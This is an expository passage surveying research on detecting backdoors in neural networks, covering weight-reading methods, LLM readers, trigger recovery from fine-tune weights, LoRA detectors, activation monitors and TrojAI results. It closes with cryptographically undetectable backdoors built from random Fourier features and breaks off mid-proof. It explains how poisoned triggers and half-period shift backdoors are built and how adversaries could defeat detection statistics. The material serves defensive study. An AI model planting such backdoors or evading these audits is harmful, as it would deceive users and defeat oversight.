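Outputs stay the same when the weights are rewritten without changing the function, but the weights contain more information, so it is not obvious which an examiner should use. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) compares the two directly in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next.

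They trained two collections of 1,000 networks and saved each network at nine stages of training. The networks in one collection learned artificial languages with four letters. Each language fixes how many more or fewer times $b$, $c$ and $d$ appear than $a$. In one language, for example, strings have one more $b$ than $a$, one fewer $c$ and two more $d$, so "abbddd" and "aabbbcdddd" are valid. There were 216 such languages. The networks in the other collection learned to recognize handwritten digits presented as a sequence of 49 small tiles. Each of these networks saw the digits rotated by its own angle.

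Four of the readers used the weights:

- Layer statistics, as described above.
- Flattened weights, which puts all the weights into one long list for an ordinary network.
- A parameter transformer, which treats the weights of each neuron as one item in a sequence.
- DWSNet, adapted to recurrent networks.

The other two readers used the networks' outputs. The fixed-probing reader learned one set of input sequences and gave it to every network. The adaptive-probing reader chose each input based on the network's earlier outputs.

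Each reader compressed a network into 16 numbers. An emulator, also a neural network, then used those numbers to imitate the original. The table gives the emulator's average error on networks trained for tasks that were not in the emulator's training data.

| Reader | Access used | Language networks | Digit networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | Weights | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Flattened weights | Weights | 0.045 | 0.024 |
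| Parameter transformer | Weights | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| DWSNet | Weights | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Fixed probing | Outputs | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Adaptive probing | Outputs | 0.015 | 0.017 |

Both probing readers beat every weight reader on both collections. On the language networks, only adaptive probing let the emulator imitate the originals well. Its average advantage over fixed probing is uncertain, though, because results varied between the 15 training runs and the confidence intervals overlap. On the digit networks, adaptive probing did no better than fixed probing.

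Herrmann and colleagues also tested whether the readers could identify a network's exact task (its language or its angle of rotation). Probing again did better than weight reading. Adaptive probing did best on the languages when it used the 16 numbers learned for emulation. It did poorly on rotation when the researchers trained it from scratch only to identify the angle, perhaps because it then had too little feedback to learn which inputs to try.

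Weight reading did best on other properties of the digit networks. DWSNet was the most consistent method for predicting a network's accuracy, its stage of training, and the gap between its performance on training data and on new data. This makes sense for the last two because they concern the network's history as well as its function, and the weights may carry traces of training that are absent from the outputs.

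The networks were small, with two layers of 32 units, and the readers had roughly equal numbers of parameters. The results are therefore weak evidence of what an expert could do with the same weights and unlimited time. They do show that a reader given more information can make worse predictions if it has trouble using that information.

### When it pays to choose the next question

The proof that adaptive probing can need exponentially fewer questions also uses these languages. Suppose a language has $k$ letters, and each letter after the first has a secret offset between 1 and $M$. A valid string contains the first letter $n$ times and every other letter $n$ times plus its offset. The examiner can submit the beginning of a string, and the function returns the letters that may come next, or nothing if no valid string begins that way.

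An adaptive examiner starts with a string containing one copy of the first letter and one of the second. They submit the string, add whichever letter the function returns, and repeat until it returns nothing. The string is then complete, and counting its letters gives every offset. This takes at most $M(k-1)$ questions.

An examiner who must write down all the questions in advance can't do this. To learn the last offset, they need a string in which the earlier offsets are right, because the function returns nothing for any other string. They have to cover every combination, which takes $M^{k-2}(M-1)$ strings. With six letters and ten possible offsets, the adaptive examiner needs at most 50 questions, while the one who writes them in advance needs at least 90,000.

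The saving is possible because each answer reveals whether the examiner is on the right track. Herrmann and colleagues prove that without such clues, adaptivity may not help. Their example is a set of $L$ functions, where function $i$ returns 0 for the input $i$ and returns any other input unchanged. In the worst case, both kinds of examiner need $L-1$ questions to identify the function. Each function is much like a model with a backdoor that has a single exact trigger, and the checksum backdoor described earlier resists adaptive testers for the same reason.

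### Weight reading on larger collections

Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, found a similar advantage for probing in non-recurrent networks. They compare reading weights to reading the code of unknown software, and probing to running it. Of the two weight readers in the table, one uses layer statistics and the other, Neural Graphs, treats each network as a graph. Both probing methods use 128 probes. As in the earlier comparison with HiddenProbe, the scores are accuracy for stored images and Kendall's τ for classifiers.

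| Networks examined | Layer statistics | Neural Graphs, weights only | Plain probing | ProbeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images, MNIST digits | 39.8% | 92.3% | 95.5% | 98.4% |
| Stored images, Fashion-MNIST | 41.8% | 72.7% | 80.8% | 87.7% |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-10 grayscale | 0.914 | 0.935 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-10 mixed designs | 0.719 | 0.817 | 0.889 | 0.932 |

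Layer statistics rank classifiers of a single design nearly as well as any other method does. They do worse than other methods when designs vary, and they are poor at recognizing stored images, a task where the connections between neurons matter more.

Kahana and colleagues then replaced the trained probes with random points or synthetic images that looked nothing like real photographs. The random probes did about as well, and on Fashion-MNIST they did better (85.6% against 80.8%). The trained probes had therefore been fitted to the training networks and did not work especially well on new ones. ProbeGen produces all its probes with one shared generator made of linear layers with no activation functions between them, a restriction that keeps the probes from becoming too specialized. It also needed between 30 and 1,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than other leading methods.

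Graph-based readers need a great deal of computation for large models because they process every neuron separately. *What Linear Probes Miss*, from May 2026, describes multi-view probing, which needs less. Despite its name, multi-view probing is a form of weight reading. Its "probes" are vectors that it multiplies by the weight matrix of a single layer, and it never runs the network.

An older method of this kind, ProbeX, multiplies the matrix $X$ by a few learned vectors, the columns of a matrix $U$, and examines the product $XU$. This can miss differences between layers. For example, let $X_1=(1,\,0)$ and $X_2=(1,\,5)$, and let $U$ be the single vector $(1,\,0)^\top$. Then $X_1U$ and $X_2U$ both equal 1. Multi-view probing also examines products such as $X^\top XU$, which depend on how the inputs to a layer relate to each other. In the example, these products are $(1,\,0)^\top$ for $X_1$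 and $(1,\,5)^\top$ for $X_2$, so they distinguish the two layers. Multi-view probing applies both kinds of product to the rows and to the columns of the matrix, which gives four views.

The test used four families of image models. Each model had been fine-tuned on 50 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, and each method had to identify which 50. Guessing gets half the answers right. Layer statistics scored about 55%, ProbeX between 73% and 88%, and multi-view probing between 78% and 92%. A harder test used adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Adapters are small sets of added weights that specialize a model. With 1,000 possible categories, multi-view probing identified the right one for 97.9% of the adapters and ProbeX for 35.8%.

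These models are far larger than the recurrent networks, and the results are much better than one might expect from reading a single layer. The shared starting checkpoint within each family probably helps. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so corresponding neurons usually stay in the same positions. An attacker could change that by shuffling the neurons before publishing a model.

### What Astra read

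All the readers described so far learned their task from hundreds or thousands of example networks. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) instead gave weights to a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Given the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network as text, and no tools, it answered with 99% confidence that the game was Breakout. The paper reports that the model could also repair networks and write them from scratch.

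Accounts of these results conflict, mainly because Astra had different kinds of access in different experiments. According to an analysis by Matthew Honnibal, cited in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), only three of the experiments used raw weights alone. In every experiment on a language model, Astra could also use Python, and in the best-known one it could run the model too. In that experiment, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues themselves explain that Astra had fixed a fault that made the model get stuck in loops while reasoning, but some accounts present the result as a gain in mathematical ability.

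One failure matters more for auditing. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Astra could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter its users), but it succeeded once it could inspect their attention patterns. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that some of the experiments rest on only three or four correct answers.

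Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the reading tests. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each read the weights of four game-playing networks, three times per network, and identified the right game in all 12 attempts. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so their correct answers had not come from guessing a popular game.

A much simpler calculation reveals most of the same information. Each input to these networks stands for one kind of object, such as the player or an obstacle, in one cell of a 10 × 10 grid. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026), three lines of code measure the size of the first-layer weights attached to each input and plot the result as a heatmap. The heatmap clearly shows the paddle in Breakout and the maze in Pac-Man. Reordering the hidden neurons doesn't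 change it, which may be why *Same Fix, Different Weights* found reordering to be a nearly trivial check on Claude's answers.

Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three games not in the original experiment. Astra recovered the layout of the board every time but missed most of the rules, which an auditor would need to know. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game, but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. The player actually hits them by choosing the action that otherwise does nothing.

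Claude Opus 5.5 showed a similar mix of skill and guesswork on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset whose standard class order puts vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Claude grouped these four outputs together and named their classes correctly. The researcher then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the new group but gave its members the names that usually belong at those positions, so it labelled cars and ships as animals. It also mistook a highly accurate satellite image classifier for an animal classifier and labelled the output for trees "frog". The researcher ran most of these tests only once.

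Language models seem to handle rewritten weights better than the trained readers do. In Cha and colleagues' experiment with six shapes, reordering and rescaling the weights reduced Astra's accuracy from 88.3% to 81.1%, while the order-independent reader's fell from 96.7% to 20.0%. Even Astra's small drop is hard to interpret, because it sometimes gave different answers to identical weights. Network size may be a bigger obstacle. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. Astra could still name games from 17,253 weights, presumably because the board's layout was so easy to recover.

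A reader can pass a reordering test without following the connections between layers. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) proposes a complementary test that changes how the layers connect by editing only the outgoing weights. A reader that gives the same answer after this edit probably hasn't used those connections.

Weight reading can be complete when a network has a simple enough structure. Astra had written a Breakout network with only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate it back into a Python program. Both could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Each produced a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Ordinary training does not produce such a simple structure. In a Breakout network trained in the usual way, nearly all the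 weights were nonzero, and no unit had a description written in advance.

The same team also ran an audit in which Astra had to pick out the poisoned model from a pair by reading files of weights, without running any code. The team trained pairs of language models with 190 million parameters and poisoned one of each pair to produce gibberish after a keyword, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. When the poison was present from the start of training, Astra succeeded in 10 of 10 runs. Its evidence was that a few rare tokens had trained weights in one model and apparently untouched ones in the other. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. When the team added the poison after training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs. Random guessing would do at least as well about 17% of the time.

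Astra also identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 pairs in which the other adapter made a harmless change of personality. Guessing would do at least that well only about 1% of the time, although all 32 pairs came from only four adapters. When the malicious behaviour depended on a trigger, Astra did no better than chance, with 13 and 17 correct out of 32 at two levels of reasoning effort. Across these audits, it never found a trigger or described what the poisoned model would do.

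## Reading a trigger out of fine-tuned weights

When Astra audited language models by reading files of raw weights, it never found a trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect models, using a calculation designed for the purpose. For all 14 backdoors, the calculation's top candidate was a piece of the trigger phrase. The models were small, and the calculation needs the base model and a few harmless fine-tunes of it for comparison.

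### What a shared base model fixes

Because fine-tuning usually leaves each neuron in its place, the reordering that makes separately trained networks hard to compare is rarely a problem for an examiner with the base model. Take the two-neuron ReLU network as the base, and suppose that fine-tuning moves one constant from −3 to −3.1:

| | Base | Fine-tuned | Difference from base | Fine-tuned, then swapped | Difference from base |
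|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Constants | 0, −3 | 0, −3.1 | 0, −0.1 | −3.1, 0 | −3.1, 3 |
| Output weights | 1, −2 | 1, −2 | 0, 0 | −2, 1 | −3, 3 |

The first difference shows that fine-tuning changed only the point at which the second neuron switches on, from 3 to 3.1. Swapping the neurons hides that small change among large, meaningless ones, but someone with the base model could often undo the swap by matching each neuron to the one it most resembles.

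An experiment from the TrojAI programme shows how much a common starting point matters. Reese and colleagues describe a detector that applies logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, directly to a model's weights. One version kept the weights in their original positions. The other sorted each layer's weights by value, which makes the order of the neurons irrelevant but discards information about position. The scores are AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

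| Models | Started from | Original positions | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, convolutional | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, MobileNet | Pre-trained model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | Pre-trained model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
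| Street scenes, vision transformer | Pre-trained model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped with three of the four groups that started from random weights. It hurt with all three groups that started from a pre-trained model, where a weight's position was useful information.

### From a weight difference to a word

Khilar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open language model, to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The poisoned versions agree with the user's suggestion if the prompt begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". Their training data also included decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", followed by honest answers. A method that only detected unusual opening phrases would therefore flag decoys as well as triggers.

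The examiner starts from the weight difference

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{reference}}.$$

The reference here is a clean fine-tune of the same base, so the subtraction also cancels some of the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. The next step is to measure how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Let $x_l[k]$ be the vector that represents token $k$ when it reaches layer $l$. Khilar obtains it by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averaging the results. The token's salience, $r_l(k)$, is the average length of the vectors that result when the weight differences act on it:

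$$r_l(k)=\operatorname{mean}_{M}\,\bigl\|\Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l[k]\bigr\|.$$

The average runs over the matrices $M$ through which the token enters the layer's attention or feed-forward part. A large value means the two models' matrices produce very different outputs for this token.

Ranking tokens by salience alone is a poor way to find a trigger. Khilar compared the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found a correlation of 0.78, so most of what salience measures has nothing to do with a backdoor. Fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same directions, and tokens that lie along those directions score highly every time.

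The remedy is to ask whether a token's salience is unusual for that token. Khilar computes it for every pair among several clean fine-tunes (five models give ten pairs) and converts the suspect's value into a standard score,

$$z_l(k)=\frac{r_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation for that token over the clean pairs. For example, suppose "the" has a salience of 0.50 in the suspect and "ledger" has 0.20. If "the" averages 0.48 among the clean pairs with a standard deviation of 0.10, its score is 0.2. If "ledger" averages 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.02, its score is 6, and it moves far ahead. On three backdoors that Khilar tested both ways, the standard score found a trigger token every time and raw salience never did.

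The method calculates these scores at ten places in the early layers and keeps each token's highest. It then discards non-alphabetic tokens and those with fewer than three letters, and returns the top remaining token. The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method returned "ledger", which ranked first of 49,152 tokens. The examiner would still need to run the model on likely completions to find the rest of the phrase and confirm the backdoor.

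Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before creating the phrases for the main test. It succeeded on all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2 and all six of GPT-2-medium, an older model with a rather different design. It also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because even the clean versions answered only 57% of questions correctly. The 14 successes on SmolLM2 and GPT-2-medium are not fully independent, since they come from six trigger phrases, but guessing could not plausibly explain them. Khilar installed every backdoor by poisoning, whereas an attacker writes a signature check directly into the weights.

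An examiner can use the same scores to label a model as backdoored or clean by setting a threshold just above the highest score from clean models. At first, this wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoor.

### A trace that outlasts the backdoor

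Khilar then reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, and the trigger still worked on 97% of prompts. The scanned weights therefore carry a trace of the trigger but are not essential to the backdoor. Further resets suggested that the mechanism is spread redundantly over the early layers, since Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers of three models to disable it. A Qwen model that had lost its backdoor during later training still yielded its trigger as the top candidate. A recovered word is thus evidence of what the model learned at some point, but the examiner has to run the model to find out whether the trigger still works.

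The largest model in the main test had about half a billion parameters. Every backdoor was for the same synthetic task, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples, a far higher share than in the pre-training attacks of Souly and colleagues. At 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only raw salience, which ranked the trigger word "protocol" between 370th and 666th. An adversary who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. So the result shows that triggers can be read from weights, but the method is far from a dependable test for a model that someone might download.

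### Detectors that only give a label

Many people share fine-tunes as LoRA adapters, which store the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W=BA$. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, a rank-16 adapter stores 65,536 numbers instead of about 4.2 million. The adapter already contains the weight difference, so an examiner does not have to subtract anything.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for a suspicious shape in this difference. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which turns one direction of input into one direction of output. The strengths of the parts are the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, and the share of the strongest is

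$$E=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

Strengths of 8, 1 and 1 give $E=0.8$, while strengths of 4, 3 and 3 give $E=0.4$. The researchers expected a simple rule that links a trigger to a response to dominate the update and make $E$ large. They calculated $E$ and four related statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, and trained a logistic regression on these 20 numbers. The regression correctly labelled all 100 test adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

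The detector achieved this perfect score under favourable conditions. It needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, all labelled, for each base model, and the test adapters had the same trigger types and poisoning rates as the training adapters. With only 50 clean test adapters per base model, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6%. The most informative statistic also varied between base models, so the researchers had not found a universal mark of poisoning.

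The detector gives no information about the trigger, but the researchers found traces of the payload in a separate analysis of the Llama adapters. They translated the strongest output direction of one matrix into tokens and looked for pieces of the word "HACKED". In adapters trained with 5% poisoned data, the first such piece ranked about fifth on average. With 1% poisoned data, no piece usually appeared in the top 20.

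Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested whether poisoned adapters can be detected from their weights at different model sizes. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 into a filter that labels prompts as attacks or as benign. With 25 poisoned training examples, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the 1.5-billion-parameter version label every attack as benign, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed near 95%. Lelle measured how much the size of the weight update varied across parts of the model. This measure separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUC fell to 0.65 at 7 billion. In the larger model, the random seed used for training affected the measure more than the amount of poison did.

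The score of 0.65 is rough because there were only four clean adapters at 7 billion parameters. Still, no similar statistic that Lelle tried scored above 0.70. Even at 1.5 billion parameters, the threshold depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. A detector trained on hundreds of labelled adapters might be more reliable, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test theirs on models above 3 billion parameters.

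As an alternative, Lelle ran each adapter on known attacks with short phrases in front of them and checked whether any phrase made it answer "benign". The thresholds, set on the small Qwen model, also worked on the larger one and on a Llama model. The test was sensitive to the choice of phrases, because the backdoor responded to almost any reference to an RFC (a type of internet standards document) but rarely to similar citations of other standards. When none of the test phrases resembled the trigger, the AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.92, and with a different trigger one of the test's two measures failed completely.

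### Using the difference while the model runs

An examiner can also use a weight difference to choose which activations to watch. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split the differences for two matrices in each layer into parts, as above, and keep the output directions of the 20 strongest parts of each. As the model processes ordinary text, they record how closely its activations align with each direction. They flag any input that takes an alignment outside the range seen so far.

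The false-alarm rate falls as the system sees more ordinary inputs. If $n$ inputs arrive in random order, the latest has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of an alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound drops below 1% after 256,000 inputs.

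Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger type and training method, all with backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the monitor caught at least 93% of triggered inputs by the end of the model's answer and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it caught only 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary text.

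The method needs no examples of the trigger, but it doesn't reveal the trigger until someone uses it. To audit models before use, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three open models and examined those with the most extreme alignments. They found, for instance, an undocumented tendency to use emoji in Qwen 2.5, which included them in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two models. But they point out that such an audit can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger. It can therefore miss a rare phrase as easily as any other test on sampled inputs.

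Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, instead trained models to describe their own changes. They made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each with a favourite topic that came up only after a secret three-digit code. They then trained one further adapter that could be added to any of these fine-tunes to make the model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On 100 fine-tunes held back for testing, the answers averaged about 4.8 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Asking 20 ordinary questions without the code scored 1.4 on one of the models. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training.

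When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the code instead, it failed on all 100 test fine-tunes for each of five models. They suggest that an adapter can name a topic just by setting off some version of the hidden behaviour, but to name a trigger it has to work backwards through the circuit that recognizes it. They compare this to a program that prints "yes" only if a cryptographic hash of the input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it may print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is infeasible.

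Khilar's results suggest that the comparison does not hold for every trigger, since a poisoned model's weights can retain readable evidence of its trigger words. But Khilar's method could not have found these codes either, because it discards digits. An examiner who knew the format would do better to run the model on all 1,000 possible codes.

### Weight analysis against trigger inversion

The TrojAI programme compared weight analysis with trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. Each round covered one kind of task, such as recognizing objects or detecting malware. The test teams trained clean and backdoored models, published some as examples and kept the rest on servers at NIST. Competing teams submitted detectors, which the servers ran on the hidden models. Since a team could submit about twice a day and adjust its detector based on the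 scores, the organizers usually held back a further set of models to measure overfitting.

The programme first scored detectors with cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and teams spent a lot of effort adjusting their stated probabilities instead of improving detection. The organizers then switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. They also made the task more realistic by publishing fewer examples. Early image rounds came with about 1,000 models, but the rounds for detecting backdoors in large language models came with 11 or 12.

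One team's weight statistics scored an AUC of 0.99 in two malware rounds and one reinforcement-learning round, and 0.95 in a language round. Processing all the models took about ten minutes in some rounds. In an object-detection round, the same approach took 34 hours and scored only 0.75. The logistic regression on raw weights scored 0.52 in that round, and the best competing entry scored 0.93.

Reese and colleagues observed that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. They suggest that a large model has more room for a backdoor, so a strong effect can come from many tiny changes, none of which stands out. A large model also provides more statistics to choose from, so a detector needs more example models to learn which statistics matter. They caution that the models compared often differ in architecture as well as size.

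They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially in the later rounds with larger models. For an image classifier, the search typically starts from clean pictures and uses gradients to alter them until the classifier changes its answer. A successful search gives the examiner a candidate trigger, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. But the search takes a lot of computation and must be repeated for every model. It may also return an ordinary adversarial example that nobody planted. Many versions assume that the trigger is a compact patch, so they can miss one that is a colour filter over the whole picture.

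Searching for the wrong kind of trigger can miss a backdoor. Some models that answer questions about pictures had backdoors that required one trigger in the picture and another in the text. One team raised the AUC on these models from 0.60 to 0.92 by searching for both triggers at once. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional methods are not feasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and triggers can be too abstract.

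The way the test teams built the models affected both approaches, so the programme's results aren't a clean comparison of the two. Weight analysis worked well on models fine-tuned from a common source, while trigger inversion did better on models trained from scratch. The TrojAI report suggests using weight analysis, which is fast, to pick out suspicious models, then trigger inversion to look for proof.

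### Without a trusted reference

A detector can still work without a reference model. When the reference model's weights were not subtracted, the AUC of the logistic regression on raw weights fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in one object-detection round and from 0.97 to 0.90 in a question-answering round, but did not change in two reinforcement-learning rounds. This detector still had many labelled models to learn from, which partly made up for the missing reference.

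Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor has no labelled examples, and its results became erratic. They applied it to five backdoored models, first with the weight differences and then with the fine-tuned weights alone:

| Model | Triggered inputs caught with the base model | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 100% | 43.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

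False alarms also rose, from under 2% to about 10%, so the monitor did no better than chance on the first model. An examiner without the base model could not know in advance which of the two models a suspect model would resemble.

The choice of reference model also affects how high the trigger's tokens rank. Khilar ranked tokens by raw salience in three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:". With a clean fine-tune as the reference, "protocol" ranked 1st, 2nd and 1st, and "Zen" ranked 12th, 37th and 24th. With the base model as the reference, "protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th, and "Zen" ranked 20th, 168th and 250th.

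The reference must also be free of the backdoor. If an attacker has poisoned the base model's pre-training data, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the suspect and its base may both contain the backdoor. Subtracting the base's weights from the suspect's then removes the evidence of the backdoor.

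## Random-feature networks whose backdoors survive full inspection

In the 2022 paper that describes the signature check, Goldwasser and colleagues also describe two backdoors for networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. A trusted reference model doesn't help detect these backdoors, because even two clean networks of this kind have entirely different first layers. To insert a backdoor, the attacker draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution. No efficient detector can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, even with every weight and all the training data, unless certain well-studied mathematical problems are much easier than cryptographers believe.

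### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. Each feature is a cosine:

$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr).$$

The inner product $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. Every entry of $g_i$ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 (a standard Gaussian), and $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The classifier adds up $m$ such features and reports the sign:

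$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\phi_i(x)\Bigr).$$

This is a network with one hidden layer of cosine neurons. Training chooses only the output weights $w_i$.

Random features are useful because they preserve similarity. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the product $\phi_i(x)\phi_i(x')$ averages $\tfrac12e^{-2\pi^2\|x-x'\|^2}$ over the random choices. This average is close to ½ for nearby inputs and falls quickly towards zero as they move apart.

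### A shift of half a period

A cosine repeats whenever $\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i$ grows by 1, and it changes sign whenever this sum grows by ½. The attacker picks a secret vector $s$ and draws every $g_i$ so that

$$\langle g_i,s\rangle=k_i+\tfrac12+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $k_i$ is a whole number and $\varepsilon_i$ is a tiny error. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds $s$ to the input. Each feature becomes

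$$\phi_i(x+s)=\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)+2\pi k_i+\pi+2\pi\varepsilon_i\bigr)\approx-\phi_i(x).$$

For example, let $s=(1,\,2.5)$, $x=(0.2,\,0.1)$ and $b=0.1$, and compare a backdoored feature with a clean one:

| | Backdoored, $g=(0.5,\,1.2)$ | Clean, $g=(0.5,\,1.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\langle g,s\rangle$ | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| $\langle g,x\rangle+b$ | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Feature at $x$ | −0.43 | −0.37 |
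| $\langle g,x+s\rangle+b$ | 3.82 | 3.56 |
| Feature at $x+s$ | 0.43 | −0.93 |

The clean feature changes to an unrelated value, while the backdoored one changes sign exactly. Since every feature in the backdoored network changes sign, their weighted sum does too, whatever the output weights are. A sum of 0.7 becomes −0.7, and the bank's refusal becomes an approval. The errors $\varepsilon_i$ add up across the features, so the proof applies only when the original sum is not too close to zero.

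Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker restrict $s$ to a few coordinates. With 10,000 inputs, for instance, $s$ might change only 100 and have length $2\sqrt{100}=20$. A secret that changes fewer inputs is less conspicuous, but it also gives an examiner an easier problem because the problem has fewer dimensions.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a variant in which $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is close to a whole number instead. Adding $s$ then leaves every feature unchanged, so two very different applications receive the same score.

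### Continuous Learning With Errors

In a clean network, the values of $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ follow a smooth bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 if $s$ has length 20. In the backdoored network, the values cluster around …, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, …, though their overall distribution has the same bell shape. The weights are still Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to $s$, so the vectors $g_i$ lie in thin parallel layers, a distribution called "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are easy to see for anyone who knows $s$, but the examiner doesn't, and in 100 dimensions there are far too many directions to try.

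Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, connected this difficulty to cryptography. Their starting point was Learning With Errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations when the examiner sees only remainders and each remainder contains a small random error. Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on its difficulty. In the continuous version, CLWE, each sample is a pair $(y,z)$, where $y$ is a Gaussian vector and

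$$z=\gamma\langle y,u\rangle+e \pmod 1.$$

Here $u$ is a secret vector of length 1, $\gamma$ is a known number, $e$ is a small random error, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. For example, if $\gamma\langle y,u\rangle=7.31$ and $e=0.01$, then $z=0.32$. The task is to distinguish these pairs $(y,z)$ from pairs in which $z$ is a random number unrelated to $y$.

CLWE produces pancakes if we keep only the vectors $y$ whose $z$ is close to ½. With $s=\gamma u$, these vectors have $\langle y,s\rangle$ close to a half-integer. If $z$ is unrelated to $y$, the same selection leaves ordinary Gaussian vectors.

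The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor turns a successful detector into a solver for CLWE:

1. Suppose an efficient detector reads all the weights and the training data, and distinguishes backdoored networks from clean ones with a noticeable advantage.
2. Take a set of CLWE pairs that may be genuine or random, and keep the vectors $y$ whose $z$ is close to ½.
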